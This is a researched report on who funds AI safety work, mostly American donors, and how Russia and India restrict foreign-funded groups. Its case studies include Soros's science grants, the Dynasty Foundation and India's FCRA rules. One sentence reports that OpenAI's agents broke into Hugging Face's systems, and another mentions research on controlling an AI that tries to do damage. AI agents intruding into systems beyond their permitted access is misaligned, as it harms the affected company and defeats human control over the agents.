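# Foreign philanthropy for AI safety and the risk of state crackdowns

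## Who pays for AI safety, and how states restrict foreign money

AI safety research is technical and policy research on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over a system and catastrophic misuse. AI safety advocacy tries to change law, government policy or public opinion on those risks. Private donors pay for a large part of both, and most of the private money comes from a handful of donors, most of them American. AI safety grants to researchers in Bangalore, Budapest or Moscow therefore usually come from abroad, and many governments restrict or punish groups that accept foreign grants.

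### Research and advocacy

Research and advocacy are easy to tell apart at the extremes. Redwood Research, a Californian laboratory, studies how to keep an AI system from doing damage even if the system is trying to, which is clearly research. A group that lobbies for a legal limit on the computing power developers may use is doing advocacy. Policy research lies between them. A study of how a government might inspect data centres is research, but if its author then urges a parliamentary committee to require inspections, that is advocacy, even if the employer, the donor and most of the wording are the same.

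Many laws on foreign money apply to "political activity" or a similar category, and officials decide what counts. Funders do not always separate political work from other work in the same way, or at all. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited applicants from anywhere in the world to seek money for technical governance work as well as work on policy, law and international coordination, so a suspicious official could read the whole programme as political.

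### The funders

Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

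There is no official register of AI safety giving. The closest substitute is a digest, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). The bulletin warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Its estimates for 2026 add up to roughly $1.8 billion. Coefficient accounts for more than half, followed by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, at $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, at $250 million. Three American funders, Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the smaller Schmidt Sciences, supply about 70% of the total. The full American share is probably higher, since some of the donors Longview advises are presumably American too.

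A group with several funders can be just as dependent on this circle. The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. A government that blocked American money would cut off most of the funders on a list like this at once.

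Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is a partial exception to the American pattern. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for him. *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025) puts his 2024 grants at $51 million across all causes. The fund's 2025 round came to about $34 million for 89 organisations, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share going to AI at 86 per cent. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, which also covers climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

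Tallinn's money is Estonian, but most of the network around it is from elsewhere. He recalled that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund will recommend grants to non-profits in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US". American legal constraints probably explain the rule, but officials in Beijing or Moscow would easily notice that US foreign policy limits where an Estonian's donations go.

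The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Its money comes largely from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth about $665 million at the time, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. People who accuse AI safety donors of wanting to stop progress tend to be thinking of campaigns like these.

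A much larger sum may be on its way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees, some of whom also intend to give, cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. None of this is AI safety money yet, and global health and animal charities also hope for a share. But one per cent of the founders' pledge would roughly equal what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. If the founders give at least that much to the field, its private funding will become even more American and more closely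 tied to a single company.

### Legal and informal restrictions

A foreign-funding law is any law that bans, caps, labels, licenses or reroutes money from abroad to domestic organisations. Rules that only require disclosure are related but milder, and governments often present the harsher laws as if they only required disclosure. The table is ordered from mild to severe.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
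|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The recipient registers and reports who pays it and for what | The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), for agents of foreign principals |
| Public label | An official status, such as "foreign agent", tells the public that a person or group acts for, or under the influence of, a foreign power or funder | Russia, since 2012 |
| Prior permission | A group needs government approval before it may accept foreign donations | India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) |
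| Caps and routing rules | The law limits the foreign share of a group's income, or forces the money through a particular bank or state body | Ethiopia, which from 2009 to 2019 kept groups with over a tenth of their income from abroad out of human rights work |
| Outright ban | The law forbids foreign money for a given purpose, or all dealings with a named donor | Russia's list of "undesirable" organisations, since 2015 |
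| Criminal liability | Staff who take or handle the money can go to prison | Egypt, where since 2014 taking foreign money to harm the national interest can bring a life sentence |

Some states regulate donors as well as recipients. In China, a foreign non-profit must find a state-approved sponsor, called a supervisory unit, before it can register an office.

This order reflects how severe the measures are on paper, but their effects in practice can reverse it. A label doesn't take away a group's money, but a university may drop a partner that has one, while a group with a reliable permit may work for years without trouble. The milder measures are also often backed by prison terms. A wilful breach of FARA, a disclosure law, can bring up to five years in prison.

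Governments can also restrict foreign-funded groups without a special law. Tax inspectors can audit a group so heavily that its staff have little time for other work. Consulates can refuse visas to the foreign scientists it invites. Police can visit its office, or an employee's parents, and ask seemingly friendly questions. Newspapers close to the government can run stories about who funds the group. These methods suit officials who want deniability, because they leave the group with no formal decision to appeal. They also leave few records, so anyone who measures repression by counting laws will miss much of it.

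A crackdown is legal or informal state action that closes, fines, prosecutes or stigmatises civil society groups, or cuts off their funds. Backlash is harm that foreign support helps cause to a whole local field, beyond the group that took the money. A donor might reasonably accept some risk of a crackdown, since a grantee can weigh that risk and decline the grant. Risking backlash is harder to justify, because it affects researchers who had no say in the grant.

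### The argument over foreign-funding laws

Some laws restricting foreign money are more than pretexts. The democratic case for them is that citizens are supposed to decide what laws they live under, and money from abroad can pay for staff, studies and advertising for a position that hardly anyone in the country supports. The donor does not vote or pay taxes there and will not live with the result. With AI safety, the imbalance in resources can be extreme. A donor with a budget of $1 billion a year could fund most of the AI policy research in a small country with a small share of that budget.

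A second reason is covert influence. Rival states do pay for front organisations, and a government cannot know which groups are fronts unless it can ask where their money comes from. Congress passed FARA in response to Nazi propaganda in the United States. More recently, Australia opened a register of foreign influence in 2018, Canada passed a law to create one in 2024 and Britain's came into force in 2025. Many democracies also ban foreign donations to election campaigns, and few people regard that as repression. Russian and Hungarian ministers who cite FARA as a precedent therefore have some basis for the comparison, though it may be misleading.

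Critics mostly answer that the laws are worded too broadly. "Political activity", "foreign influence" and "the public interest" can cover nearly anything a research institute does, from a conference to an opinion article. Officials cannot enforce such a law against everyone it covers, so they tend to enforce it against the groups that annoy them, and other groups learn what to avoid.

Defenders can reply, correctly, that some vagueness is unavoidable, since people who run covert operations will design them around any precise definition. We can therefore conclude little from the existence of a law alone. Much depends on what the state must show. FARA requires that a person act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, though "request" is a loose word that American non-profits have complained about for years. A law that applies as soon as money arrives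 from abroad requires no such link, and treats a malaria charity and a propaganda outlet alike until an official decides otherwise. Independent courts matter at least as much, because a vague term does less damage where a judge can narrow it.

Researchers comparing countries have found that laws restricting foreign funding have spread worldwide, and since 2024 some US politicians have directed similar suspicions at AI policy groups. Donors can no longer assume that the risk is limited to authoritarian states.

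### Why AI safety might fare differently

Most evidence on foreign-funding laws comes from human rights, environmental, media and health groups. It is uncertain whether AI safety groups would be treated the same way, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse treatment. Each reason is a hypothesis that the country cases could confirm or contradict.

Governments regard AI as a strategic technology, which is one reason to expect them to treat foreign funding for AI safety more harshly than other foreign philanthropy. A foreigner who pays for tests of a country's best AI models might learn far more that a defence ministry would want to keep secret than one who pays for bed nets. If this drives suspicion, states will probably restrict technical research, especially access to models and data, as well as advocacy.

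Some AI safety donors also want AI development to slow down, or want governments to be able to stop it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities, alongside constructive uses of AI. In a country trying to catch up with the United States, a rich foreigner who argues for slowing down can seem to want the country to stay behind. If this suspicion drove a crackdown, advocacy groups would suffer first. Technical researchers would suffer mainly when officials confused them with advocates, or when both groups drew on the same grant.

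The donors' ties to a few companies also expose them to a more pointed accusation, that safety rules protect American incumbents. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Coefficient also has AI investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Chen (2026), who founded the grant platform Manifund and is not hostile to the field, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI as well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

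The financial ties do not show that donors direct research to suit the companies, and at least one case suggests otherwise. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct the independent investigation. Redwood is a Coefficient grantee, with more than $70 million recommended for its next two years. An official who wants to accuse donors of directing research may still treat the ties as proof.

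However, states also want AI systems that work and do not cause disasters, and some already pay for related work. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes up to £300 million in British government funding and company commitments for using AI against biological threats. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the lab does not study AI's own dangers and Britain was never likely to crack down on American donors. State interest can also hurt foreign donors, because a government that funds its own safety researchers has less need to tolerate foreign money. If the hypothesis is right, foreign donors should do best when they contribute to programmes that the host government runs or has formally approved.

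Much of the work is technical, which may also protect it. A paper on detecting deception inside a neural network does not criticize ministers or call for protests, and the researchers can publish in ordinary journals and hold university posts. How much this protects them depends on whether officials look at what a group does or at who funds it.

Global health offers a partial check on that last point, because the same fortune pays for both global health and AI safety. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) reported that Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, plan to give $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, including $2 billion to expand work on malaria. If a government welcomes that money but turns away the same donor's AI grants, the donor's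 nationality cannot be the whole explanation. The subject of the research matters less than people in AI safety might hope if the government turns away both.

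## Russia: from welcome science grants to the foreign agent label

In 1995 a Russian parliamentary committee thanked George Soros, the Hungarian-born American financier, for his grants to basic science. In 2015 the Justice Ministry put the country's largest private science funder on its register of foreign agents, although the donor was a Russian spending his own fortune. Both donors funded basic science, most of it uncontroversial, so the subject of the research can't explain why officials treated them so differently.

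### The International Science Foundation

The Soviet state had paid for nearly all Soviet science. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, federal spending on civilian science fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Physics Today reported in January 1993 that a senior physics researcher earned no more than $12 a month, less than a bus driver. Western scientists, some of whom knew their Soviet colleagues from earlier exchanges, sent what help they could. At first they had almost no legal way to transfer money, so visitors carried cash into the country and handed it out at conferences.

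Soros offered far more, pledging $100 million over two years in December 1992 to a new International Science Foundation. It began with emergency grants of $500, roughly a year's salary. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) describes the rules. Applicants needed three articles published since 1988 in international journals or leading Soviet ones. They also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research, and could not have worked abroad for more than three months in 1992 or earned more than $1,000 that year. Everyone who met these conditions got the money. The foundation then ranked applicants by the standing of the journals they had published in, and gave about 2,000 of the highest-ranked another $1,000 each to divide among their research teams.

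The foundation used such a mechanical rule because it wanted to pay people within months. The rule also bypassed the institutes and academies that had controlled research funds, which was one of Soros's aims. More than 20,000 Russian researchers, over a sixth of the country's natural scientists, received an emergency grant.

The foundation awarded its larger project grants, worth $10,000 to $100,000 according to The Moscow Times, through ordinary competition. Webb reported in *The Scientist* that panels for each discipline and more than 200 American and European reviewers were about to fund some 900 proposals, at a cost of $45 million to $50 million. Dezhina and Graham calculate that the foundation alone supplied 12.6 per cent of Russia's spending on basic research in 1994 and 13.6 per cent in 1995. Vladimir Fortov, who had run the state's own fund for basic research, guessed in 1995 that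 foreign sources of all kinds were paying for about half of the country's basic research.

In January 1995 a Moscow newspaper published a leaked report by the Federal Counterintelligence Service, a successor to the KGB. The report accused Soros's foundation of using grants to buy secret scientific information, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *KGB-Era Suspicions Lurk Within Russia's Refurbished Spy Agency*. It also named American universities, think tanks and the Peace Corps, and recommended stricter secrecy laws and a clampdown on Russian scientists' contacts with Westerners. The worry had some basis, since most of the country's research had been military and thousands of scientists were describing unpublished work to foreign reviewers.

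Other parts of the state did not support the report. Boris Saltykov, the science minister, called the people who wrote it "incompetent idlers" living off the taxes of poor scientists. The education and science committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, held hearings and asked the security service to comment, but the service ignored the request. *Almighty Soros?* (Khokhlova and Klimentov, 2026) recounts that the committee ended by thanking Soros and recommending tax breaks for his other Russian foundation, the Cultural Initiative. The security service replied that it would keep that foundation under surveillance.

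The science foundation outlived the accusations and later wound down for unrelated reasons. Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation* that Soros had always meant it as a stopgap, and that other donors had not followed with more permanent grants.

Soros's funding for school history textbooks met more opposition than his science grants. Russian liberals in the education ministry ran the textbook programme, and Russian authors wrote the books. In one of them, a history of the twentieth century that sold over two million copies, Alexander Kreder held Stalin partly responsible for the Second World War. Communist and far-right deputies attacked the books for years, and between 1997 and 1999 three regional parliaments advised schools to avoid them. Khokhlova and Klimentov conclude that the attacks on Soros helped discredit a reform that was largely homegrown.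 This backlash came while his science grants still had supporters in government.

### What the grants achieved

Scientists who win grants tend to be better than those who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would exaggerate the effect of the money. Ganguli avoided this problem by using the three-article rule. If two physicists each published two papers in 1992, and one had an earlier paper from 1988 while the other's was from 1987, only the one with the 1988 paper qualified. The two are otherwise much alike, so any jump in later output at the 1988 cutoff probably comes from the grant.

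Crossing the eligibility line raised the recorded chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points, because many eligible scientists never applied, the original applications had not survived, and she had to match names across databases. Scientists just over the line published about 0.4 more papers each in 1994–97 than those just under it. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives a rough effect of 2.6 extra papers per grant received. Her fuller statistical model gives 1.9 for the same years.

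She estimates that a grant added 4.8 papers between 1994 and 2002, from a baseline of 3.5. Grants also raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1998–2002, her measure of staying in science, by 40 percentage points from a baseline of 50 per cent. The foundation paid about $100 for each additional paper. The grants kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and funders. In Moscow they had little effect on whether people stayed in science, but seem to have reduced emigration.

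These are large effects for $500, and dividing by a small jump magnifies any error along with the result. Her second, more cautious method compares scientists just above and below the line, whether or not they took the money, and finds that eligibility raised yearly output by about 20 per cent. Both methods also describe scientists who barely qualified, and leading scientists might have kept publishing without the grant. The journal version, *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), keeps the main finding that grants more than doubled publications at the margin, and describes the effects as long-lasting.

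The grantees were less impressed. Dezhina and Graham cite surveys in which almost a quarter of them believed in 1995 that the programme was preventing emigration, but by 1998 nearly all thought it could not solve that problem. The surveys are compatible with Ganguli's estimates, since a grant can persuade some scientists to stay without fixing the low wages that tempt scientists to leave.

### The 2012 law and Ecodefense

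State funding began to recover in 1999. In 2001 the Academy of Sciences, which ran most basic research, told its institutes to watch their researchers' foreign contacts more closely. A scholar quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Move to Restore Soviet-Style Controls on Science Feared* had already been asked to report international projects and grants. Soros briefly considered leaving Russia. The Academy then replaced the order with a milder one.

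Parliament passed the foreign agent law in July 2012, after a winter of mass protests over a disputed election. Vladimir Putin blamed the protests partly on American encouragement. The law applied to non-profit groups that received any amount of money from abroad and engaged in "political activity", meaning attempts to influence state decisions or to shape public opinion for that purpose. Science, health care and the protection of plants and animals did not count as political. Groups covered by the law had to register themselves and mark everything they published with the words "foreign agent", a term that in Russian suggests a spy.

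Almost no group registered. In 2014 parliament therefore let the Justice Ministry add groups without their consent, and by December 2015 the register held more than 100, including research and environmental organisations, according to Human Rights Watch (2015).

Ecodefense, an environmental group from the Baltic exclave of Kaliningrad, was one of the first groups the ministry added to the register, in July 2014. It had campaigned against a nuclear power station that the state was building there, and the ministry treated the campaign as political activity despite the exemption for protecting plants and animals. This reading of the statute was defensible, because Ecodefense did want to change a government decision. But it makes any environmental group that takes foreign money and opposes a state project a foreign agent, so the exemption protects only groups that don't oppose such projects.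 The same reading would apply to a foreign-funded AI safety group that campaigned against a state-backed laboratory.

Ecodefense refused to call itself a foreign agent or to pay the fines that followed. In 2019 the authorities opened criminal cases against its director, Alexandra Korolyova, over the unpaid fines, and she left for Germany.

### The Dynasty Foundation

Dmitry Zimin, a radio engineer who had made a fortune in mobile telephones, set up the Dynasty Foundation in 2002. It became the largest private funder of physics research in Russia and gave about $30 million in total to scientists, teachers, festivals and lectures, according to Physics Today's *Russian scientists launch nonprofit research foundation* (2015). It also ran summer schools and paid for translations of popular science books. The biologist Mikhail Gelfand wrote in The Moscow Times that it sent individual applications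 to peer review and published its accounts, and that people used to judge other Russian foundations, private and state, against it.

The ministry put Dynasty on the register in May 2015. *Branded 'foreign agent,' Russia's Dynasty Foundation to close* reports that the ministry counted Zimin's own money, which he confirmed he kept in bank accounts abroad, as foreign funding. It counted Dynasty's grants to Liberal Mission, a think tank that spread liberal ideas under the economist Yevgeny Yasin, as political activity. Science was exempt, but these side grants were enough to bring the whole foundation under the law.

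Dynasty therefore had no foreign principal, so a law like FARA would not have covered it. The Russian law defined foreign ties only by where the money came from, so officials could apply it to a Russian's savings held abroad.

A Moscow court fined Dynasty 300,000 rubles (about $5,600) for failing to register as a foreign agent, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia's Dynasty Science Foundation 'on Brink of Closure' After Foreign Agent Fine* (2015). Dynasty could easily have paid, but the label would probably have ended its work with state science programmes, schools and libraries. Zimin had vowed to close the foundation if the ministry listed it. He withdrew the 435 million rubles ($7.6 million) he had set aside for 2015, and in July the board voted to dissolve the foundation.

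Hundreds of researchers had signed open letters in Dynasty's defence. Most of the people who lost support had nothing to do with Liberal Mission. But nobody ordered Dynasty to close, and other groups on the foreign agent register kept operating for years, so some of the loss came from Zimin's refusal to accept the label.

His family continued his philanthropy through a new Zimin Foundation. Prosecutors banned that too in August 2025, accusing it of supporting people "hostile to Russia". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia declares charitable Zimin Foundation ‘undesirable organisation’* (2025) links the ban to 30 grants the foundation had made to exiled media and research projects that had lost American funding.

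### Undesirable organisations and MacArthur's exit

The foreign agent law dealt with recipients, and in May 2015 Russia added a law aimed at donors. It allows the prosecutor general to declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", without a court's approval, if he deems it a threat to the constitutional order, defence or security of the state. The organisation must then stop all work in Russia, banks may not handle its money, and Russians who keep working with it risk fines and then prison.

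On 8 July 2015 the upper house of parliament published a "patriotic stop list" of twelve foreign organisations that it wanted officials to investigate. The list included the MacArthur Foundation, an American grantmaker with a Moscow office since 1992. Two weeks later MacArthur announced it would leave. Meduza (2015) reported that MacArthur's president, Julia Stasch, blamed the two laws, which she said made it "all but impossible" for international foundations to work effectively in Russia. The foundation said it took no money from the US government and had never supported political activities.

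The MacArthur Foundation's *Our Work in Russia* reports that the foundation paid $5 million to 41 Russian organisations in 2014, its last full year of grantmaking there. Russia's upper house cut off that money without any formal decision against the foundation. Leaving early helped the grantees in one way, because a ban would have exposed anyone still working with MacArthur to prosecution.

MacArthur had also partnered with the Russian government, as cautious donors are often told to do. Around 2000, it funded research centres at Russian universities jointly with the Russian education ministry and the Carnegie Corporation, another American foundation. The partnership gave MacArthur no lasting protection, but the programme was long past its peak by 2015, so this case shows only that official favour can expire.

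Soros's welcome expired too. At the end of November 2015 prosecutors banned two of his foundations.

### Strasbourg's judgment and the 2022 law

In 2013, Ecodefense and other groups began challenging the foreign agent law at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court ruled on 61 applications from 73 organisations on 14 June 2022. It found that Russia had violated their freedom of association, read together with freedom of expression (Voorhoof, 2022, *European Court of Human Rights*).

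The judges ruled against the measures because they were not "prescribed by law", since groups could not foresee what would count as political activity or foreign funding, and because they were not necessary in a democratic society. DW's *European court rules against Russia's foreign agent law* (2022) quotes the court's finding that the political-activity test had "produced incoherent results". The court also found that Russia had enforced the dissolution of one applicant after judges had told it to wait.

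The applicants won on nearly every point, but the judgment changed nothing for them in Russia. By then the foreign agent law had driven dozens of groups to disband. Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body behind the court, in March 2022 after invading Ukraine. Three days before the judgment, Putin signed a law under which Russia would not carry out rulings that took effect after 15 March. The Council could now put pressure on Russia only through publicity.

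A month later Putin signed a broader foreign agent law, which took effect in December 2022. Parliament had already extended the label to media outlets and individuals, and the new law dropped the requirement of foreign money. "Foreign influence" is now enough, which covers any support from abroad, including organisational, scientific and technical help, as well as influence through persuasion or "other means". The person must also engage in a listed activity, but these include publishing material for an unlimited audience. An AI researcher in Moscow who received free computing time from a foreign laboratory and wrote a blog post could arguably qualify. The label has heavy consequences for a scientist, because foreign agents may not teach at state universities or receive state funding.

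During 2025 the register of foreign agents passed 1,000 entries, and Russia added Yale University to its list of undesirable organisations, which had passed 200. Both lists have kept growing. In July 2026 the ministry added Boris Nadezhdin, an anti-war politician, to the foreign agents register nearly a month after he filed papers to run for the Duma, according to The Moscow Times' *Anti-War Politician Boris Nadezhdin Branded ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026).

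The penalties have grown as well. Since March 2025 much of what foreign agents earn in Russia, such as royalties and rent, has gone into accounts they cannot use until they lose the status. Since October 2025 a criminal case has required only one earlier penalty, rather than a second breach of the rules within a year. A law in force since September 2026 also bans foreign agents from public-service advertising and gives banks three days to answer the ministry's requests for financial data. The government newspaper Российская газета, in *Путин ужесточил контроль за иностранными агентами* (2026), reports that the banking rule covers people who might be added to the register as well as those already on it.

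### Need for the money, or distrust of the donors

By 2015 Russia could easily do without private science money. Soros's foundation had supplied about an eighth of spending on basic research in the mid-1990s, while the money Zimin withdrew in 2015 came to roughly 0.1 per cent of federal spending on civilian science. When Saltykov defended Soros, he was also defending his own scientists' income, but no minister had much of a stake in Dynasty. The same explanation fits the events of 2001, when the best Russian institutes still got a quarter or more of their budgets from abroad and the Academy retreated.

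The timing fits this explanation less well. Science funding started to recover in 1999 and oil revenue then soared, but the foreign agent law came only in 2012. If need alone had protected foreign donors, they should have been in serious trouble several years earlier. The state's wealth also doesn't explain why the ministry picked Dynasty. Vladimir Potanin and Oleg Deripaska, two businessmen on better terms with the Kremlin, also had foundations that supported students or young scientists. The state could have replaced their money just as easily, but the ministry left their foundations alone.

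Distrust better explains why the state chose this target. Zimin paid for liberal ideas as well as physics, and his son Boris had publicly donated to opposition leader Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption group. Distrust also explains the timing, since the foreign agent law followed the protests of 2011–12 and the pressure on donors increased after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

The KGB had accused Soros of working with Western intelligence as early as 1988, and the 1995 counterintelligence report made much the same accusation. Over the next twenty years the suspicion hardly changed, while the people who held it became far more powerful. In 1995 a minister and a parliamentary committee could publicly contradict the security service and win, but by 2015 parliament itself was drawing up the stop list.

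The most plausible explanation combines the two. While Russia needed the money, some officials had a reason to defend the donors. Once it no longer did, the donors had few defenders left when the political attack came. The evidence is too limited to show which mattered more, because Russia's economy, parliament and relations with the West all changed over the same years.

The donors' conduct seems to have made little difference to how they were treated. Dynasty used peer review and published its accounts. Soros left Russians in charge of the textbooks, but nationalists still attacked the books as foreign. Zimin could perhaps have escaped the label in 2015 by keeping his money in a Russian bank, but that would not have been a safe defence under the 2022 law.

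## India: permission to receive foreign money, and groups accused of slowing development

In India, a group needs the home ministry's permission before it can receive foreign money, whereas Russia's foreign agent law let groups take the money and then labelled them foreign agents. Governments led by both Congress and the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) have been suspicious of foreign donors. Indira Gandhi's Congress government passed the first Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in 1976, during the Emergency, when it had suspended civil liberties. A later Congress-led government replaced it with a stricter act in 2010. The BJP, in power since 2014, has tightened the law again and enforced it harder.

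### How a group gets permission

The Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), a set of official questions and answers, describes two routes to receiving foreign money. An association that has operated for at least three years can apply for registration, which lasts five years and lets it accept money from any foreign donor. A newer group has to apply for prior permission, which covers one donor and one defined project. Election candidates, legislators, judges, public servants, political parties, news media and "organisations of a political nature" cannot use either route.

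That last category could have covered most advocacy. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the Indian Social Action Forum, that the government could not apply the category to groups that support citizens' protests without taking part in party politics. An AI safety group that campaigned for a law could fairly argue that it was not "political" in this sense.

All foreign donations must first arrive in an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. The recipient can then move the money to other banks or branches. Every year, it files audited financial statements that name its donors.

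Parliament added the bank rule in 2020, along with several others. *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Act, 2020* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2020) forbids a recipient to transfer foreign money "to any other person". Before that, registered groups could pass it to one another, and large Indian charities collected foreign grants and shared them among village organisations. The act also cut the share of foreign money that a group may spend on administration from 50 to 20 per cent, and doubled the maximum suspension of a group's registration to 360 days.

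The cap on administrative spending is a problem for research groups because most of their money goes on salaries. An older rule exempts the pay of staff who collect or analyse "field data" at organisations that mainly do research. It is unclear whether testing a language model counts as analysing field data.

The Press Information Bureau calls the FCRA "a registration and disclosure regime" and compares it with FARA and the newer registers in Australia, Britain and Canada. The comparison is fair for the annual accounts, but registering under FARA doesn't require the US Justice Department's approval, whereas an Indian group that the ministry turns down can't lawfully take foreign money. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, has also found India's restrictions too broad. According to ICNL's *India’s FCRA Amendment Rules 2026*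 (2026), a briefing by a non-profit that specialises in civil society law, the task force rated India only partially compliant in 2024 because the restrictions cover every foreign-funded group, whatever the risk.

### Losing permission

The ministry can cancel a registration for a false statement, a breach of the act or two years without "reasonable activity", or if it considers cancellation in the public interest. In mid-2026, 14,449 registrations were active, 22,498 had been cancelled and 15,212 had expired, according to *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*, an analysis by Sriram (2026) for the non-profit PRS Legislative Research. About 16,200 groups were active in 2024–25, and together they received about 230 billion rupees ($2.7 billion) that year.

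These totals are a poor measure of political repression, because the ministry has cancelled thousands of registrations for missing paperwork. In 2017 it cancelled several hundred because the organisations had failed to file returns five years running. They included Delhi University, Jawaharlal Nehru University and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, a government engineering college that the government was presumably not trying to cut off from foreign funds. An education ministry official told Business Standard that such institutions did not need to file at all.

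A group can appeal to a High Court against cancellation. But Sriram points out that if the ministry refuses to renew, the act gives the group neither a hearing nor an appeal. The Press Information Bureau correctly replies that courts can still review a refusal, but a constitutional petition is slow, and the group has no foreign income while it waits.

### The Supreme Court on the 2020 rules

Several charities challenged the 2020 amendments, but the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of them in *Noel Harper v Union of India* in April 2022. The judges held that nobody has an absolute right to receive foreign donations and that Parliament could have banned them outright. They accepted the government's argument that money became hard to trace once it passed through a chain of groups. They softened only the identification rule, allowing Indian office-bearers to provide a passport instead of an Aadhaar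 number, the national biometric identifier.

The court did allow a charity to pay an outside firm or expert to help with its own programme, because this counts as using the money rather than transferring it. The act forbids transfers, in which the charity gives the money to a recipient for the recipient's own work. An Indian institute with a foreign grant can therefore commission a study from a freelance researcher, but it can't award that researcher a grant to study whatever the researcher thinks is important.

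### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the ministry gave groups with prior permission three years to receive their money and four to spend it. The next month it began requiring applicants that publish material to submit a certificate from the newspaper registrar stating that they do not circulate news.

The Ministry of Home Affairs made the larger changes on 22 June 2026, in its *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). Registered groups used to describe their work under one or more of five broad headings, such as "educational" or "social". They must now choose from 105 listed purposes and name the states where they work, and they need approval to add a purpose or a state. AI safety isn't on the list, but "Research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs" is, so a technical laboratory would fit. Nothing on the list obviously covers a campaign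 to change AI law.

Some of the other new rules would affect AI safety donors in particular:

- A group must spend at least a million rupees (roughly $11,000) of foreign money over two years to keep its registration. A student group living on a few thousand dollars a year would fail this test however active it was.
- Annual returns must give the name, address and email of the ultimate donor when money comes through a donor-advised fund or another intermediary. Much AI safety money travels this way.
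- Groups with foreigners in senior positions will "ordinarily" be ineligible, unless the foreigners are of Indian origin. The definition of a senior position includes anyone with "control over, or responsibility for" the group's affairs. ICNL warns that a foreign donor with approval rights over a project might count, though no court has yet tested that reading.
- A group with prior permission gets its next instalment only after spending three-quarters of the last one and undergoing a field inquiry.

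The annual form also asks for every publication by the group and its senior staff, next to a reminder that they may not produce news or current affairs. In *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, Sriram doubts that the ministry had the power to impose the list of purposes, because the act mentions only the five headings. A court could strike down the list.

A separate bill, not yet law, would go further. Under the present act, if the ministry cancels a group's registration, the group must give up whatever it bought with foreign money. The bill would extend this to groups that let their registration lapse or fail to get it renewed. A new authority would hold the assets, return them if the group regained its registration in time, and otherwise pass them to government departments or sell them. It would also take assets bought only partly with foreign money, unless the group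 could separate out the Indian-funded portion.

Sriram gives the example of a village library that a charity built with foreign money and now runs cheaply. To keep the building, the charity would have to go on finding foreign donors, because it must spend a million rupees of foreign money every two years. An AI laboratory that bought its servers with a foreign grant would be in the same position. However, the bill would cut the maximum prison term from five years to one.

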